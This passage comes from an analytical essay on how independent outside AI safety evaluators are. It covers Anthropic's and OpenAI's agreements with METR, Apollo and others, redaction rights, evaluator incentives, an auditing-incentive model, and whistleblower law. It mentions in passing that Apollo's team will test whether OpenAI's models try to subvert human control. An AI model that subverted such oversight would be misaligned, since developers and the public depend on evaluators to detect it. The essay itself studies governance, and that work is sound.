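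Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI replied that it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

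The companies were reasonably worried that an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival. But some of their proposed safeguards would create new problems. One was to have the developer's staff watch the evaluators, which would discourage employees from speaking openly to them. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would give them more to lose by annoying their only client.

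Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms of the agreement with METR that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, but they have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the embedded team works separately from other METR staff, including those collaborating with Anthropic on other projects, to prevent leaks.

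Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest do narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review. An evaluator has a clear reason to be agreeable when the company it is assessing will decide whether to give it more rights. A new evaluator does have to show that it can keep secrets, but Anthropic could test that by controlling only redactions, not whether the evaluator publishes.

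Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It gives the four groups some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and saved copies of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't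 be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo Research's terms are the most detailed. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control. OpenAI chooses which of its staff the team can talk to. If another employee approaches the team, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, though they can ask OpenAI to approve more people.

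| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's risk staff | One chapter of a report | Selected material and approved staff |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Narrow categories of information | Anything, since it must approve publication | Confidential information, and what staff say if nobody can confirm it |

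These terms matter most for personal incentives when Apollo talks to staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an OpenAI evaluator told Apollo that her manager had pressed her to soften a finding. Unless she was on the approved list, Apollo would have to tell OpenAI that she had approached it. Apollo could then publish her account only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo proved it without her. Apollo would have the useful right to report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but readers wouldn't know what OpenAI had declined to confirm.

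The rule has some merit, since a disgruntled employee can be wrong and a company deserves protection from rumours. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But after the October dismissals, two of which the researchers blamed on their contact with outside evaluators, few staff are likely to risk these conversations.

The other agreements also have weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked like contract work. He also relays The Information's report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The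 refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but Goodfire's owners also know that the company it is assessing might pay billions for it.

None of the four agreements covers the pay of OpenAI's own evaluators or the pressure on them. The agreement with Transluce comes closest, because Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model does what people intend.

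### METR's own incentives

According to NPR, METR is a non-profit that takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of models. It assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. But METR has disclosed that its free use of computing power and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". An organisation that studies the newest models can't do much without access to them, so losing that access could hurt it more than losing a fee.

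Anthropic also had some control over what METR wrote. It could review and edit the summary of the Opus 5.5 assessment, though METR approved the final text. For the review of the February Risk Report, the two organisations' confidentiality agreement let Anthropic check METR's text before publication, mainly to redact sensitive information. Because the process was a pilot, Anthropic also held a general veto. METR disclosed this in an appendix and said it wanted future checks to cover redactions only. The October agreement set that limit for METR's embedded team.

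Anthropic never used the veto, although the review was quite critical. This suggests that METR felt able to criticise. But METR may still have held back some criticism to avoid a veto, and we can't tell from the published text whether it did.

METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI at first planned for them to spend two days on site. They stayed for six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

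Their reasoning is defensible, because the public may end up knowing less if a harsh report means that no company invites the evaluator again. But the same argument applies to every report, so an evaluator who accepts it could soften each one slightly, in good faith and for the sake of safety. METR and Redwood disclose this consideration, which lets readers allow for it, but readers still have to guess how much to allow, just as they would with an evaluator who disclosed that she owned shares in the company.

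### Rewards that auditors can lose

Unpaid work by a few non-profits is unlikely to be enough for a whole industry. If a government paid auditors instead, it would have to decide what to reward. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two schemes in a mathematical model. A bounty pays auditors only when they catch an unsafe company. A "vigilant incentive" pays every auditor but takes the money back from those who fail to catch an unsafe company.

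In the model, each auditor first decides whether to be thorough. A thorough auditor loses 1 before any government payment and catches an unsafe company with probability 0.6. A careless auditor breaks even and catches nobody. Companies see which kind of auditor they face, and then decide whether to develop AI safely. The government's payment is 1.2. The table shows what an auditor earns.

| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, careless |
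|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Suppose companies behave well only when the auditor is thorough. Under the bounty scheme, a thorough auditor has nobody to catch and loses 1, however large the bounty is. Under the vigilant scheme, she keeps the 1.2 and comes out 0.2 ahead, while a careless auditor loses the payment. With these companies, being thorough pays best when

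*g* > *c*/(1 − *q*²)

where *g* is the payment, *c* is the extra cost of being thorough and *q* is the chance that a careless auditor catches an unsafe company anyway. With *c* = 1 and *q* = 0, any payment above 1 is enough. If *q* were 0.5, the payment would have to exceed 1.33. (The chance is squared presumably because companies compete in pairs and the auditor must catch both to keep the money.)

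Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that gradually copied whoever was earning more. With bounties, auditors stopped investing in detection, and companies stayed unsafe even where society would have preferred them to be safe. With vigilant incentives, many but not all auditors stayed thorough, because once companies are always safe, a careless auditor earns 1.2 and a thorough one only 0.2 (top row of the table). Auditors therefore become complacent, and some companies then become unsafe again.

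This differs from Tirole's model, in which the employer prevents corrupt deals by rewarding the supervisor for bad news, because the two models deal with different problems. Tirole's supervisor sometimes comes across evidence and might hide it, so a reward for disclosing it works. In Bova and colleagues' model, auditors have to spend money to find anything, and nobody hides what they find. An AI evaluator might skimp on elicitation or play down a high score, so one kind of reward may not be enough.

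The model also rests on assumptions that may not hold for AI:

- The government can force every company to use an auditor.
- Companies can see how thorough their auditor is.
- Auditors never accuse a safe company.
- Somebody always finds out when an auditor has missed unsafe behaviour.

The most doubtful assumption is that a wrong rule-out will come to light, since it may never do so. If a missed danger emerged only one time in ten, a careless auditor would keep the payment nine times in ten, so the payment would have to exceed 10 rather than 1 to make thoroughness worthwhile. Auditors who could lose that much would also have a strong reason to call safe AI systems dangerous, which the auditing model doesn't allow them to do.

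Bova and colleagues modelled organisations, not individual employees. A developer could try something similar with its own evaluators by delaying their bonus for several years and cancelling it if they had missed a dangerous capability. No developer appears to do this.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who checks again

A developer that chooses its own auditor can get a lenient report even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor independently has a 30% chance of sincerely judging a model safe enough. A developer that is assigned an auditor has a 30% chance of a pass, but if it can ask three auditors for their initial views and hire the most lenient, its chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

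Assigning auditors at random stops companies from choosing lenient ones, and paying auditors from a central fund means they don't lose a client over a harsh report. The Gujarat experiment, which combined both with random re-checks, is the best evidence for any of the remedies here. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar measures for AI, including standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also propose a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of them work for organisations that carry out evaluations and would gain from more demand for audits, although the proposed rules would also restrict those organisations.

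No leading developer appears to have accepted an evaluator it didn't choose. Anthropic has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, but it would still choose the evaluator. Assigning evaluators at random would also require a pool of qualified organisations with no conflicts of interest, and there are currently only a handful to choose from.

A developer could re-check results at random without creating a new institution. It could draw a fifth of its safety findings by lot and have a second team repeat the work, with freedom to try stronger elicitation. If the second team caught half of all shaded results, an evaluator who shaded one would have a 10% chance of exposure. In the earlier example, where she gains 100, the penalty would have to reach 1,000 to deter her completely. Re-checking half of the findings would lower that to 400. The second team may share the first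 team's employer and hopes for the launch, so an embedded evaluator would be a better choice. No developer appears to have announced such a lottery, and Gujarat left out the re-checks when it adopted the other reforms.

### What the law requires

NPR reported in September 2026 that no law required developers to have outsiders evaluate their models. The White House Accord, which the leading developers signed that month, is voluntary and doesn't specify how reviews should work. The law does more to protect whistleblowers, at least those who can point to a serious danger or a broken rule.

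- **California.** SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which should cover most safety evaluators. Transformer notes that it covers fewer people than an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, and sets a higher bar for what they can disclose. Employees can also sue over retaliation under the state's general labour code, according to Debevoise.
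- **Illinois.** SB 315 is due to bring in outside audits from 2028.
- **New York.** The RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Section 740 of the labour law already lets workers sue if an employer punishes them for raising certain concerns.
- **European Union.** The AI Act recommends outside evaluation of the largest developers' models but doesn't require it. A 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The EU has also had a secure online tool for such reports since late 2025.

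These protections work better against fabricated results than against subtly slanted ones. An evaluator who sees a colleague choose a convenient scoring rule may have no legal violation to report and may be unable to show that the choice endangered anyone. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer whose evaluators had convinced themselves that a model was safe would have a good chance of qualifying for that exemption.

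None of these laws appears to restrict how a developer pays the people who test its models. Under any of them, an evaluator can own shares in the company, report to the manager in charge of the launch and receive a bonus if it happens on time, and the company doesn't have to disclose any of this in the system card.
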